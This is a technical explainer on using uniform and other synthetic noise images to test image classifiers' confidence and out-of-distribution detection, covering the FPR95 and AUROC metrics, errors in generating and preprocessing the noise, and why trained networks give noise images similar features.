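# Testing image classifiers with uniform noise: what the results show about confidence and out-of-distribution detection

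## What a noise test asks of a classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers are neural networks trained on a large collection of labelled photographs. The best-known collection, ImageNet, has 1,000 classes, many of them animals. The classifier also returns a probability for every class, and its users want the top probability to drop when a picture shows something outside the list. One way to check this is a noise test, in which the tester runs pictures with random pixel values through the network and compares the output with the output on real photographs.

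The test is easy to run, and researchers have used it since at least 2016. Its results are harder to interpret than they look, because "the classifier passed" can mean either that the top probability was low on noise or that some number computed from the network was lower on noise than on photographs. A classifier can meet either criterion without meeting the other.

### From pixels to probabilities

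An image enters the network as an array of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The layers transform this array in turn, and the final layer outputs one real number per class, the logit. The softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of a $K$-class network into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The class probabilities are all positive and add up to one. The predicted label is the class with the largest probability. That probability is the classifier's confidence, which many papers call the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

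Suppose a network with three classes, dog, bird and fish, gives an image the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, so the probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 after rounding, and the network labels the image "dog" with confidence 0.94. Subtracting 8 from every logit gives −4, −7 and −8 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An image with low logits for every class can therefore receive the same confidence as a clear photograph of a dog. Softmax also assigns no probability to "none of these". The closest the network can come is to spread its probability evenly across all $K$ classes, which gives a confidence of $1/K$, or 0.11 for nine classes and 0.001 for a thousand.

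The network has to pick a class whatever the picture shows, and ordinary training doesn't teach it to do otherwise. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-dog classifier shown a picture of an airplane. Training rewarded only the features that tell cats from dogs, so if the airplane happens to have some of those features, the classifier can label it with high confidence. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, *[Re] Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data* (2026) reports that each pure-noise image was assigned to one of only three classes, while unfamiliar photographs were spread more evenly over the ten.

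### Scores, thresholds and two measures of separation

An in-distribution (ID) input is an image of the kind that the classifier learned to label. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is an image that contains none of the classes in the training set. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) applies this definition strictly and doesn't count an image as OOD if it contains an object from a trained class, even in the background. Other authors use "out-of-distribution" for any change in the data, including changes that leave the label valid, such as grain on a photograph of a dog. Under the strict definition, that photograph is still ID. An image made entirely of noise has no correct label, so it is OOD.

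A detector is a classifier together with a score and a threshold. The score $S(x)$ should be higher for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. Confidence is the simplest score. Others use the raw logits or the feature vector, which is the list of numbers in the layer just before the class outputs. The detector accepts an image if $S(x)$ reaches the threshold $\tau$ and rejects it as OOD otherwise.

Any threshold trades one kind of error for another, and two summary measures dominate the literature. FPR95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) fixes the threshold $\tau_{95}$ at the value where the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, and then counts the OOD inputs that slip through:

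$$\text{FPR95} = \Pr\big(S(x_{\text{OOD}}) \ge \tau_{95}\big)$$

Lower is better. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big(S(x_{\text{ID}}) > S(x_{\text{OOD}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big(S(x_{\text{ID}}) = S(x_{\text{OOD}})\big)$$

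A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means the score does no better than chance, and a value near 0 means the score ranks the two groups in the wrong order.

Suppose five photographs have confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and five OOD images have 0.92, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. Accepting at least 95% of five photographs means accepting all five, so the threshold is 0.60. Three of the OOD images reach it, so FPR95 is 3/5, or 60%. Pairing each photograph with each OOD image gives 25 pairs, and AUROC is the fraction in which the photograph has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. Each of the top three photographs is higher in all five of its pairs. The photograph at 0.90 is higher in four, and the one at 0.60 is higher in two and ties in one. The total is 21.5 out of 25, an AUROC of 0.86. If the weakest photograph had a confidence of 0.93 instead of 0.60,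 the threshold would rise to 0.90, FPR95 would fall to 20% and AUROC would rise to 0.96, without any change in the network's response to the OOD images.

Papers differ in whether they treat ID or OOD inputs as "positive". *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses a score that should be high on OOD inputs, and its AUROC measures how often they score higher than ID inputs. Treating ID inputs as positive and flipping the sign of the score gives the same AUROC, but it changes the meaning of "false positive". When OOD inputs are positive, a false positive is an ID photograph that the detector wrongly flags, whereas in FPR95 as defined above it is an OOD image that the detector wrongly accepts.

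### Why testers reach for uniform noise

In a uniform noise image, the value of every colour channel of every pixel is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A few lines of code can produce any number of these images, at any size, and nobody has to label them or check them for objects. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives the reason for handwritten digits: the chance that uniform noise produces a digit image is zero or close to zero.

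Unlike uniform noise, photographs used as OOD data may contain objects from the classifier's own classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the datasets commonly used as OOD for ImageNet. Leaving unclear cases out of the count, they found an object from an ImageNet class in 59.5% of the images from Places, a collection of scenes, and 57.0% of those from Species, a collection of plants, animals and fungi. Only two datasets were below 5%. Such errors do the most harm to the scores of good classifiers. For example, a strong network correctly identified a roadside pole in a picture of an empty desert road, but the evaluation would have counted its high confidence as a mistake. The same researchers built a clean replacement, the 5,879-image NINCO dataset, by looking through every image themselves, which uniform noise does not require.

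The drawback of this certainty is that cameras will hardly ever produce a uniform noise image. Bitterwolf and colleagues use sets of simple generated images as unit tests, since any good detector should reject them. They suggest counting a set as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of it, and they keep these results out of the averages over natural images. Noise results should probably be reported separately too, because failing such an easy test is hard to excuse but passing it is only weak evidence that a detector is good.

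Noise also stays OOD when the list of classes changes, which is not true of photographs. A superclass task combines ImageNet classes into broader ones, such as all dog breeds into "dog". The most relevant one here is Restricted ImageNet. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) introduced it because adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images, is hard and takes a lot of compute on the full 1,000 classes. The paper's text mentions eight groups but its table lists nine, all animals, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses the same nine. Both papers trained their networks only on images from those groups, so a photograph of a mushroom is an ordinary ID input for a full ImageNet classifier but an OOD input for a Restricted ImageNet one.

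Worst-case noise is a noise image that the tester has altered, within a small fixed limit per pixel, to make the classifier as confident as possible. Hein and colleagues call it adversarial noise. In their experiments, the alteration raised the mean confidence of a normally trained CIFAR-10 network from 0.825 to 1.000 and cut its AUROC from 0.827 to 0.035.

### Where the practice came from

The protocol goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which later work usually cites by its conference date, 2017. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using a trained network's maximum softmax probability as the score, without changing the network.

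Hendrycks and Gimpel tested how well this worked with both real images and noise. Their networks for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, received Gaussian noise, whose values come from a normal distribution, and photographs of scenes. A third network, a small one with three layers trained on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, received handwritten characters, printed characters, black-and-white photographs, Gaussian noise and uniform noise. Uniform noise had a minor part in the original paper because only the digit classifier received it.

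Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, state that they follow this setting, and they extended uniform noise to the CIFAR networks, using 10,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, used the same noise sets to test a network with an extra output that learns to estimate whether the network's own prediction is right. By then the noise sets were a standard part of the benchmark, and researchers reused them along with the rest of it.

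*Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) still reports results on uniform noise and on adversarial variants, but an ImageNet comparison in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses five sets of natural images and no noise. The softmax score has lasted better than the noise test. It is one of the baselines in that comparison, and *AOE* (2026) uses it as its OOD score.

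The early results do not support any general statement about how networks treat noise. Liang and colleagues tested the softmax baseline on uniform noise with a Wide ResNet, a common image network. The baseline's FPR95 was 1.6% when the network was trained on CIFAR-10, but 98.2% when the same architecture was trained on CIFAR-100, where the detector accepted nearly every noise image.

### Low confidence and separation

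Hendrycks and Gimpel reported the mean confidence on each noise set and the AUROC with confidence as the detection score. Hein and colleagues reported the same two numbers for noise they had blurred. The table gives both numbers for normally trained networks.

| Source | Training set | Noise | Mean confidence on noise | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | MNIST | Uniform | 0.83 | 0.99 |
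| Hendrycks and Gimpel | MNIST | Gaussian | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | CIFAR-10 | Gaussian | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | CIFAR-100 | Gaussian | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Hein and colleagues | MNIST | Blurred | 0.463 | 0.998 |
| Hein and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Blurred | 0.825 | 0.827 |
| Hein and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Blurred | 0.614 | 0.672 |

A digit classifier that averages 83% confidence on random static is overconfident, yet its confidence separates static from real digits almost perfectly because it is even higher on real digits. The two CIFAR networks of Hendrycks and Gimpel have the same mean confidence on Gaussian noise, but their AUROCs for separating it from photographs differ by nine points. In the results of Hein and colleagues, the CIFAR-100 network is less confident on noise than the CIFAR-10 network but separates it from photographs less well, because its mean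 confidence on its own test photographs is only 0.751, compared with 0.949 for CIFAR-10. Readers therefore need a network's confidence on photographs as well as on noise to judge how well it separates the two.

AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores. Halving all ten scores in the worked example lowers the mean for the OOD images from 0.62 to 0.31 but leaves AUROC at 0.86 and FPR95 at 60%.

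How well a network separates noise from photographs also depends on the score used, so a network whose confidence fails on noise may pass with another score. For the CIFAR-100 Wide ResNet that accepted 98.2% of uniform noise, Liang and colleagues reduced FPR95 to 0.1% with ODIN, a method that rescales the logits and slightly alters the input before computing the softmax score. They had tuned ODIN on held-out images from the same noise set, so the figure is optimistic. The result still shows that the network responded differently to noise than to photographs, in a way that plain confidence did not reflect.

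Researchers disagree about what result to require of a classifier. Hein and colleagues regard low confidence far from the training data as a minimal requirement for any classifier. Hendrycks and Gimpel accept a weaker result. They consider softmax probabilities misleading as direct measures of confidence but useful for telling groups of inputs apart. Li and colleagues object to both uses, arguing that uncertainty about which trained label fits an input differs from uncertainty about whether any of them fits.

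The choice of measure depends mostly on how the classifier's score will be used. If a program shows "bird, 83%" to a user, or uses that probability to weigh the consequences of errors, then high confidence on noise is a fault no matter how good the AUROC is. If the program only compares the score with a threshold, all that matters is how well the score separates noise from in-distribution images. The objection of Li and colleagues applies in both cases, but it does not make the measurement worthless. It means that ordinary training does not guarantee a good result on noise, so the tester has to measure it for each network and each score.

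## Generating the noise images

An image drawn as uniform noise may no longer be uniform noise when it reaches the network. The tester draws an array of numbers with a chosen width and height, and often saves it as an image file. The file then goes through the same resizing, cropping and normalising as the photographs. These steps suit photographs, in which neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, but they can halve the contrast of noise or create coloured blocks in it. The classifier still returns a confidence, so its output doesn't reveal the change.

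Most of these errors show up in the standard deviation of the pixel values, which measures contrast, or in the correlation between neighbouring pixels, which should be zero.

### Drawing the values

Many ImageNet networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels. To make one uniform noise image of that size, the program draws 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 independent numbers between 0 and 1. The uniform distribution over this range has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.289. With so many values, a single image should match both figures to within about 0.002, so the tester can use it to check the noise generator.

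A program that draws one number per pixel and copies it to all three channels produces grey static. The standard deviation of each channel is still 0.289, so checking it doesn't reveal the error. Pixel brightness varies about 50% more than in true uniform noise, where independent channels partly cancel each other out. Another mistake is to reset the random seed before every image, which makes all the images identical, so the classifier gives each one the same confidence.

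The number of images differs widely between studies. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 per noise type, and Bitterwolf and colleagues used 400. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), a collection of industrial photographs for OOD research, includes 12,500 synthetic images in 25 classes. Four hundred is enough for most purposes. If a detector accepts 10% of all possible noise images, the rate measured on 400 of them will usually be within 3 percentage points of 10%, and the rate measured on 10,000 will usually be within 0.6 points.

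### Choosing a size and storing the file

The simplest method is to generate the noise at the network's input size and use it directly from memory, without saving it to a file. Testers who want to treat noise exactly like photographs save it as an image file first. Bitterwolf and colleagues, for example, gave all their generated images the sizes and file formats of random ImageNet samples.

Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the program has to multiply each random fraction between 0 and 1 by 255 and round the result. Rounding has almost no effect on the noise. If the program skips the multiplication, converting the fractions to whole numbers usually cuts off the decimals and leaves 0, so the image is black and the test no longer uses uniform noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues use black images as a separate unit test because some detectors that mostly pass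 on plain colours fail completely on black.

The file format matters more than the rounding. PNG files keep every value exactly. JPEG, the format of nearly all ImageNet photographs, saves space by discarding fine detail, so it alters uniform noise, which has a great deal of it.

JPEG compression first separates brightness from colour, and many encoders then average the colour part over blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. In uniform noise, this averaging alone lowers the standard deviation of each channel from 0.289 to about 0.22, assuming the decoder repeats the averaged colours. The encoder then divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 values, represents each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. Fine patterns have larger steps because viewers hardly notice their loss in a photograph. At quality 50, the standard step for the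 finest brightness pattern is 99 on the 0 to 255 scale. In uniform noise, the strength of that pattern has a standard deviation of about 49, so rounding sets it to zero in roughly two thirds of blocks.

The tester can find this error by loading the saved file and comparing it with the original array. PNG is the better default. If the photographs are JPEGs and the noise is not, a score could in principle reflect traces of compression instead of the content, but that risk seems small because uniform noise differs from photographs in much more obvious ways. A tester who prefers JPEG should report the quality setting and call the images compressed noise.

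### Resizing and cropping

A common procedure for ImageNet photographs resizes the image so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then crops it to the central 224 by 224 pixels. Cropping uniform noise leaves uniform noise, but resizing it usually doesn't, because each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones.

Suppose the tester draws noise at 448 by 448 pixels and halves its width and height by averaging blocks of 2 by 2. Averaging four independent values halves the standard deviation from 0.289 to 0.144, which lowers the contrast. The values also bunch around 0.5 and no longer follow a uniform distribution. In general, averaging blocks of $k$ by $k$ pixels divides the standard deviation by $k$.

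The reduction is less regular for other sizes. Many ImageNet photographs measure 500 by 375 pixels. If a noise image of that size shrinks to a shorter side of 256, the result depends on the software:

- Bilinear resizing that widens its average when it shrinks an image, as in the Pillow image library, leaves a standard deviation of about 0.13.
- Bilinear resizing that only blends the four nearest pixels leaves about 0.19.
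- Nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies single pixels, leaves 0.289.

The same file can thus produce three different tests, and it can also produce different tests for different networks. The networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues compare have input sizes including 224, 256 and 384 pixels, so a stored noise image must be shrunk more for some than for others.

The standard preprocessing alters even noise drawn at exactly 224 by 224. It enlarges the saved image to 256 by 256 before cropping it back to 224, and the bilinear interpolation lowers the standard deviation to about 0.19. Saving the noise at 256 by 256 avoids this problem because the resizing step then leaves the image unchanged.

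Enlarging small noise images also changes the test. Noise images made for CIFAR networks are 32 by 32 pixels. Enlarging them to 224 by 224 with nearest-neighbour interpolation turns each pixel into a 7 by 7 block of one colour, so the network receives a mosaic of 1,024 coloured squares, with 3,072 independent values instead of 150,528. The standard deviation is still 0.289, so checking only the contrast will not reveal the blocks. The correlation between horizontal neighbours does reveal them. It is about 0.86, because six out of seven neighbouring pairs lie within the same block.

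Evidence from photographs suggests that the choice of resizing affects results. Liang and colleagues made two OOD sets for their CIFAR networks from the same ImageNet pictures, one by cropping patches of 32 by 32 pixels and the other by shrinking whole images to that size. For a DenseNet, a common image network, trained on CIFAR-100, the softmax baseline accepted 67.8% of the cropped images and 82.2% of the shrunken ones at the usual 95% threshold. The two sets also differ in content, because a patch rarely shows a whole object, so the gap does not measure the effect of resizing alone.

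The tester should generate uniform noise at the classifier's input size and not resize it, unless the claim is about how a complete system handles a noise file. In that case, the tester should run the system's full procedure, including any resizing, and report how much contrast remains.

### Normalising

Most networks expect each colour channel to be shifted and scaled so that the training photographs have a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1. For a pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1, the network receives

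$$x' = \frac{x - \mu}{s}$$

The usual ImageNet constants for red, green and blue are $\mu$ = 0.485, 0.456, 0.406 and $s$ = 0.229, 0.224, 0.225. Dividing 0.289 by these values of $s$ gives standard deviations of 1.26 for red, 1.29 for green and 1.28 for blue. The table compares these correct values with the results of common mistakes. Cells with three means list them in the order red, green, blue.

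| What the tester does | Mean at the network | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws from 0 to 1 and normalises once | 0.07, 0.20, 0.42 | 1.26 to 1.29 | −2.1 to 2.6 |
| Draws from 0 to 1 and does not normalise | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0 to 1 |
| Draws from −1 to 1 and does not normalise | 0 | 0.58 | −1 to 1 |
| Draws standard normal values and does not normalise | 0 | 1.00 | No limit |
| Draws from 0 to 1 and normalises twice | −1.83, −1.16, 0.05 | 5.5 to 5.8 | −11.4 to 9.9 |
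| Keeps the 0 to 255 scale and normalises once | 555 to 567 | 323 to 330 | −2 to 1,136 |

Leaving out normalisation is the easiest of these mistakes to make, because noise generated in memory never passes through the code that loads and normalises photographs. An unnormalised red value between 0 and 1 at the network's input corresponds to a pixel value between 0.485 and 0.714, and the other channels have similarly narrow ranges. The network in effect receives faint grain on a light, slightly warm grey, with less than a quarter of the intended contrast. If the tester also forgot to normalise the photographs, accuracy on them would probably drop and reveal the error. When only the noise is affected, accuracy on the photographs is normal and the faulty noise result looks valid.

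Drawing noise directly in the normalised space is correct for some constants. Some networks use 0.5 for both $\mu$ and $s$, which turns pixel values from 0 to 1 into values from −1 to 1, so drawing uniformly between −1 and 1 gives the right noise. Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used either 0 to 1 or −1 to 1 "depending on the input space of the classifier". However, they standardised their CIFAR photographs channel by channel, which gives pixel values from about −2 to 2. If they drew the noise after that step, it had at most about half the contrast of full-range uniform noise.

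Standard normal values come closer to the right contrast, but with the ImageNet constants, 3 to 4% of them correspond to pixel values below 0 or above 1, which ordinary image files cannot contain.

Double normalisation tends to happen when a tester normalises images before passing them to a network that already includes the step. Software for adversarial attacks often builds normalisation into the model so that the attacker can state the size of a change in pixel units. This error and the 0 to 255 error are both immediately visible in the minimum and maximum of the input.

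### Different noises under the same name

Published recipes for Gaussian noise vary so much that some are closer to uniform noise than to other Gaussian recipes. Liang and colleagues drew each value from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1, then clipped it to the range from 0 to 1. The limits of that range are only 0.5 standard deviations from the mean, so about 31% of the values become exactly 0 and another 31% exactly 1. In nearly a quarter of the pixels, all three channels are 0 or 1, which makes the pixel black, white or one of six pure colours. After clipping, the standard deviation is 0.43, much higher than the 0.289 of uniform noise.

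Bitterwolf and colleagues also use a mean of 0.5 and clip to the same range, but they choose each image's standard deviation at random from seven values: 0.05, 0.075, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.05, clipping changes almost no values, and the image is nearly plain grey. At 0.5, clipping sets about 32% of the values to 0 or 1. After clipping, six of the seven settings have less contrast than uniform noise, whereas Liang and colleagues' version has more, so a detector's results on one version may not carry over to the other.

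Rademacher noise has only two values. Bitterwolf and colleagues set each channel of each pixel to 0 or 1 with equal probability, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest possible for values in this range. In mathematics, a Rademacher variable takes the values −1 and 1. If a tester feeds those values into the network without normalising them, the input has a standard deviation of 1, compared with about 2.2 for pixel values of 0 and 1 normalised with the ImageNet constants.

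To make shuffled-pixel noise, Bitterwolf and colleagues take a random photograph from the ImageNet validation set and rearrange its pixels, keeping each pixel's three channels together. The resulting image has the same colours and contrast as the photograph but none of its layout. If a detector rejects uniform noise but accepts shuffled pixels, it may be relying on the unusual colours or contrast of uniform noise.

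All the noises described so far have the same spatial frequency content. Spatial frequency measures how quickly values change across the picture. Independent pixels contain slow and fast changes in equal measure, and shuffled pixels have almost the same balance. Photographs consist mainly of slow changes, so smoothed noise is closer to them in this respect.

For smoothed noise, Bitterwolf and colleagues blur a uniform noise image with a Gaussian filter whose size they choose between 10 and 85 pixels. They then stretch the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Without stretching, the result is a plain grey image, because the blur removes almost all the contrast. If the filter size is its standard deviation, a 10-pixel blur cuts the contrast from 0.289 to about 0.008, or two steps on the 0 to 255 scale, and an 85-pixel blur leaves about a quarter of a step. Saving the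 blurred image as whole numbers before stretching it is as harmful as not stretching it, because the rounding destroys most of the pattern.

Two of their other recipes show how much such details matter. Their smoothed version of shuffled pixels uses filters of 1 to 8 pixels and doesn't stretch the contrast, so stronger blurs leave less of it. A 1-pixel blur keeps about 28% of the original contrast and an 8-pixel blur about 4%. For blobs, they set each channel value to 1 with a probability of 70% and to 0 otherwise, blur the image by 1.5 to 4 pixels, and set values below 0.75 to 0. Only about 6 to 28% of the values remain above 0, forming patches with sharp edges on a black background.

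| Noise | Standard deviation of pixel values | Spatial frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.289 | Equal at all frequencies |
| Gaussian, variance 1, clipped | 0.43 | Equal at all frequencies |
| Gaussian, seven settings, clipped | 0.05 to 0.36 | Equal at all frequencies |
| Rademacher, 0 or 1 | 0.50 | Equal at all frequencies |
| Shuffled pixels | Same as the source photograph | Nearly equal at all frequencies |
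| Smoothed uniform, stretched | Varies; values span 0 to 1 | Low only |
| Blobs | Varies with the blur | Mostly low, with sharp edges |

Some published descriptions leave out too much for a reader to rebuild the images. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe one set as samples from an "isotropic Gaussian distribution" but give no mean or variance. Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Untrustworthy Predictions in Neural Networks by Geometric Gradient Analysis*, define their Gaussian noise as draws from "a uniform distribution with unit variance". They probably meant the clipped normal distribution, because they cite Liang and colleagues as a model for their noise sets. Read literally, the description gives values spread evenly over a range 3.46 wide. If that range is centred on 0.5, 71% of the values fall outside the 0 to 1 range of pixel values, and the description does not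 mention clipping.

### What to record

Another person can regenerate a noise set from the following details:

- the distribution with all its parameters, any clipping or stretching, and whether each channel has its own draw
- the number of images, the random seed and the software version
- the width and height at the time of drawing, and the file format, with the quality and colour settings for JPEG
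- the resizing method, including whether it averages when it shrinks an image, and the crop size
- the normalisation constants, and whether the step happens inside or outside the network
- the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and neighbour correlation of each channel at the point where the image enters the network

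## How a trained network responds to a noise image

Two uniform noise images of 224 by 224 pixels differ at practically every pixel. As points in a 150,528-dimensional space, they are about 158 apart, compared with 388 for a black image and a white one. Yet a trained network tends to turn both noise images into nearly the same feature vector, so it gives them nearly the same class probabilities. A test on a thousand noise images may therefore measure little more than the network's response to a single image. The confidence of that response varies widely between networks, and two well-known results seem to predict opposite values for it.

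### From pixels to class outputs

ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, starts by sliding 64 filters across the image. Each filter is a grid of weights covering 7 by 7 pixels in three colour channels. At each position, the network multiplies the 147 values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. The filter moves two pixels at a time, so each filter produces 112 by 112 responses.

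The next step, ReLU (rectified linear unit), replaces every negative response with zero and leaves the positive ones alone. Later layers apply further filters to the outputs of earlier ones, and the grid of positions shrinks until it measures 7 by 7. Each of these 49 positions holds 2,048 numbers. The network averages each number over the 49 positions, a step called global average pooling, and the 2,048 averages form the feature vector $f$. The logit for class $k$ is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, the bias:

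$$z_k = w_k \cdot f + b_k$$

Noise contains no objects, but it still produces a strong signal. For example, suppose a filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour in one colour channel. On uniform noise, the difference is negative as often as positive, so it averages zero. ReLU sets the negative differences to zero, which raises the average to 1/6. A plain grey image gives exactly 0, and most photographs give a low value because their neighbouring pixels are similar. Later layers can use the steady positive signal from noise as evidence for a class.

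### Why different images give nearly the same features

The average response of the simple filter hardly changes from one noise image to the next. A 224 by 224 channel contains almost 50,000 pairs of horizontal neighbours, and the average over all of them is usually within 0.001 of 0.167. The average response of each real filter in the first layer is similarly stable, because every noise image contains the same mixture of random patterns at thousands of positions. Average responses to photographs vary much more, because one photograph may be mostly sky and another mostly fur. With noise images, the second layer and those after it therefore receive patterns that differ in detail but have the same statistics.

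Global average pooling reduces the remaining differences. Suppose that one of the 2,048 numbers varies between positions with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the 49 values were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{49}$, a sevenfold reduction. They are not independent, because neighbouring positions draw on overlapping parts of the image. By the last layer of ResNet-50, the area that can influence a single position is wider than the image itself, although pixels near its centre count most. If the average correlation between two positions is $\rho$, the standard deviation of the pooled value is

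$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + 48\rho}{49}}$$

With a correlation of 0.1, the reduction falls from sevenfold to about threefold, and with a correlation of 0.3, it is less than twofold. Pooling alone therefore can't guarantee a tight cluster, and much of the averaging has to happen in earlier layers.

A tester can measure how tightly noise images cluster by recording the feature vectors of a few hundred of them and computing the vectors' average distance from their mean. Dividing this distance by the same figure for photographs gives the spread of the noise images relative to that of photographs.

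### What differs in a vision transformer

A vision transformer divides an image into patches instead of sliding filters across it. A common version cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and converts each patch into a vector. It then updates these vectors layer by layer through attention, in which each patch receives a weighted average of information from all the patches, with weights that depend on the patches' content. The network computes the class outputs from either one extra vector, which collects information in the same way, or the average of the patch vectors.

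If attention gave all 196 patches equal weight, independent fluctuations would shrink by a factor of 14. They would shrink far less if attention concentrated on a few patches. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves that a transformer for tabular data gives the same prediction for every input far from its training data, but the proof assumes that attention is nearly even for such inputs. Measurements are needed to determine whether this assumption holds for noise images in a vision transformer. It is plausible that noise images cluster in a vision transformer, but the argument for this is weaker than for a convolutional network.

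### Evidence that noise images cluster

The finding that CIFAR-10 noise images fall into only three classes comes from Lee and Lee (2023), in *[Re] Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data*. They were replicating a training method for datasets in which some classes have far fewer images than others. A common way to balance such a dataset is to repeat photographs from the rare classes. The method they replicated replaces some of these repeats with noise in the last phase of training.

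Lee and Lee recorded feature vectors from a Wide ResNet for 50 new noise images, 50 photographs from one CIFAR-100 class and 50 photographs from each CIFAR-10 class. They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. The noise images formed one cluster, separate from all ten trained classes, while the photographs from the unfamiliar CIFAR-100 class were scattered among several of them. The network assigned the 1,000 noise images to classes 2, 4 and 6, which are bird, deer and frog in the usual numbering.

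This network was trained on noise, so it is a poor guide to how ordinary networks behave. However, the noise images also clustered in a comparison network trained on repeated photographs without noise. The plots cannot show how tight either cluster was, because t-SNE does not preserve distances.

Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks also tend to give different noise images the same label. *What do CNN neurons learn* (2020) reports that a ten-class network labelled nearly all random noise images "bird". The label stayed the same when the researchers retrained the network from different initial weights and when they switched to the VGG-16 architecture. A network trained only on cats and dogs labelled every noise image "cat".

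*Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) gives the labels that four standard ImageNet networks assigned to 1,000 Gaussian noise images. The noise had the same mean and variance as ImageNet photographs, so its contrast was probably somewhat lower than that of uniform noise.

| Network | Most common label | Second most common label |
|---|---|---|
| BN-Inception | Chain mail, 99.3% | Prayer rug, 0.3% |
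| VGG16 | Doormat, 98.9% | Sandbar, 1.0% |
| DenseNet121 | Prayer rug, 93.6% | Chain mail, 6.0% |
| ResNet50 | Window screen, 78.8% | Jean, 13.7% |

This is a very strong concentration for a network with 1,000 classes. The paper suggests that networks start from a few "base classes" with simple shapes, such as grids, and stay there when an image offers no further information. A simpler explanation is that these objects have a fine, repetitive texture, so the filters that respond to it also respond to noise.

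The percentages are shares of images and do not measure confidence. A network could label every noise image "doormat" while giving that label a probability of only 0.02. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) reported a similar result after running 100 random noise images through Inception-v4, another ImageNet network. The highest average probability was 0.084, for "kite", a bird of prey, followed by 0.031 for "envelope". The top five classes together received 0.196, whereas an even spread over 1,000 classes would give any five classes 0.005.

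The paper also gives a standard error of 0.028 for the "kite" figure. If this really is a standard error over 100 images, the probability was close to 1 on about eight of them and close to 0 on the rest. It is more likely the standard deviation between images, in which case most images had similar probabilities, as expected from clustering. Neither "kite" nor "envelope" fits the texture explanation well.

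When noise images have more varied structure, the network's predictions spread across more classes. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) built a million noise images from wave-like patterns derived from CIFAR-10 photographs and ran them through ImageNet networks. ResNet152 predicted just over half of the 1,000 classes at least once. This is only a loose comparison with less varied noise, because even very rare labels turn up in a million images, and because the images were 32 by 32 pixels while the networks had trained at 224 by 224. The result is still consistent with the averaging argument, which requires every image to have the same statistics.

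### Why training may leave noise behind

Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, offer an explanation based on training. Before training, when the weights are random, a network gives nearly the same feature vector to every input. Training then moves the feature vector $F(x)$ of an image $x$ at the rate

$$\frac{dF(x)}{dt} = -\sum_m \Theta(x, x_m)\, g_m$$

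Here $x_m$ is a training image and $g_m$ describes how the loss (the error that training reduces) changes with that image's features. $\Theta(x, x_m)$ measures how much a weight change that moves the features of $x_m$ also moves those of $x$. If $\Theta(x, x_m)$ is small for every training image, $F(x)$ stays near its starting point. In a small network trained on MNIST digits, the features of digits moved away from the common starting point, while those of clothing photographs stayed close to it.

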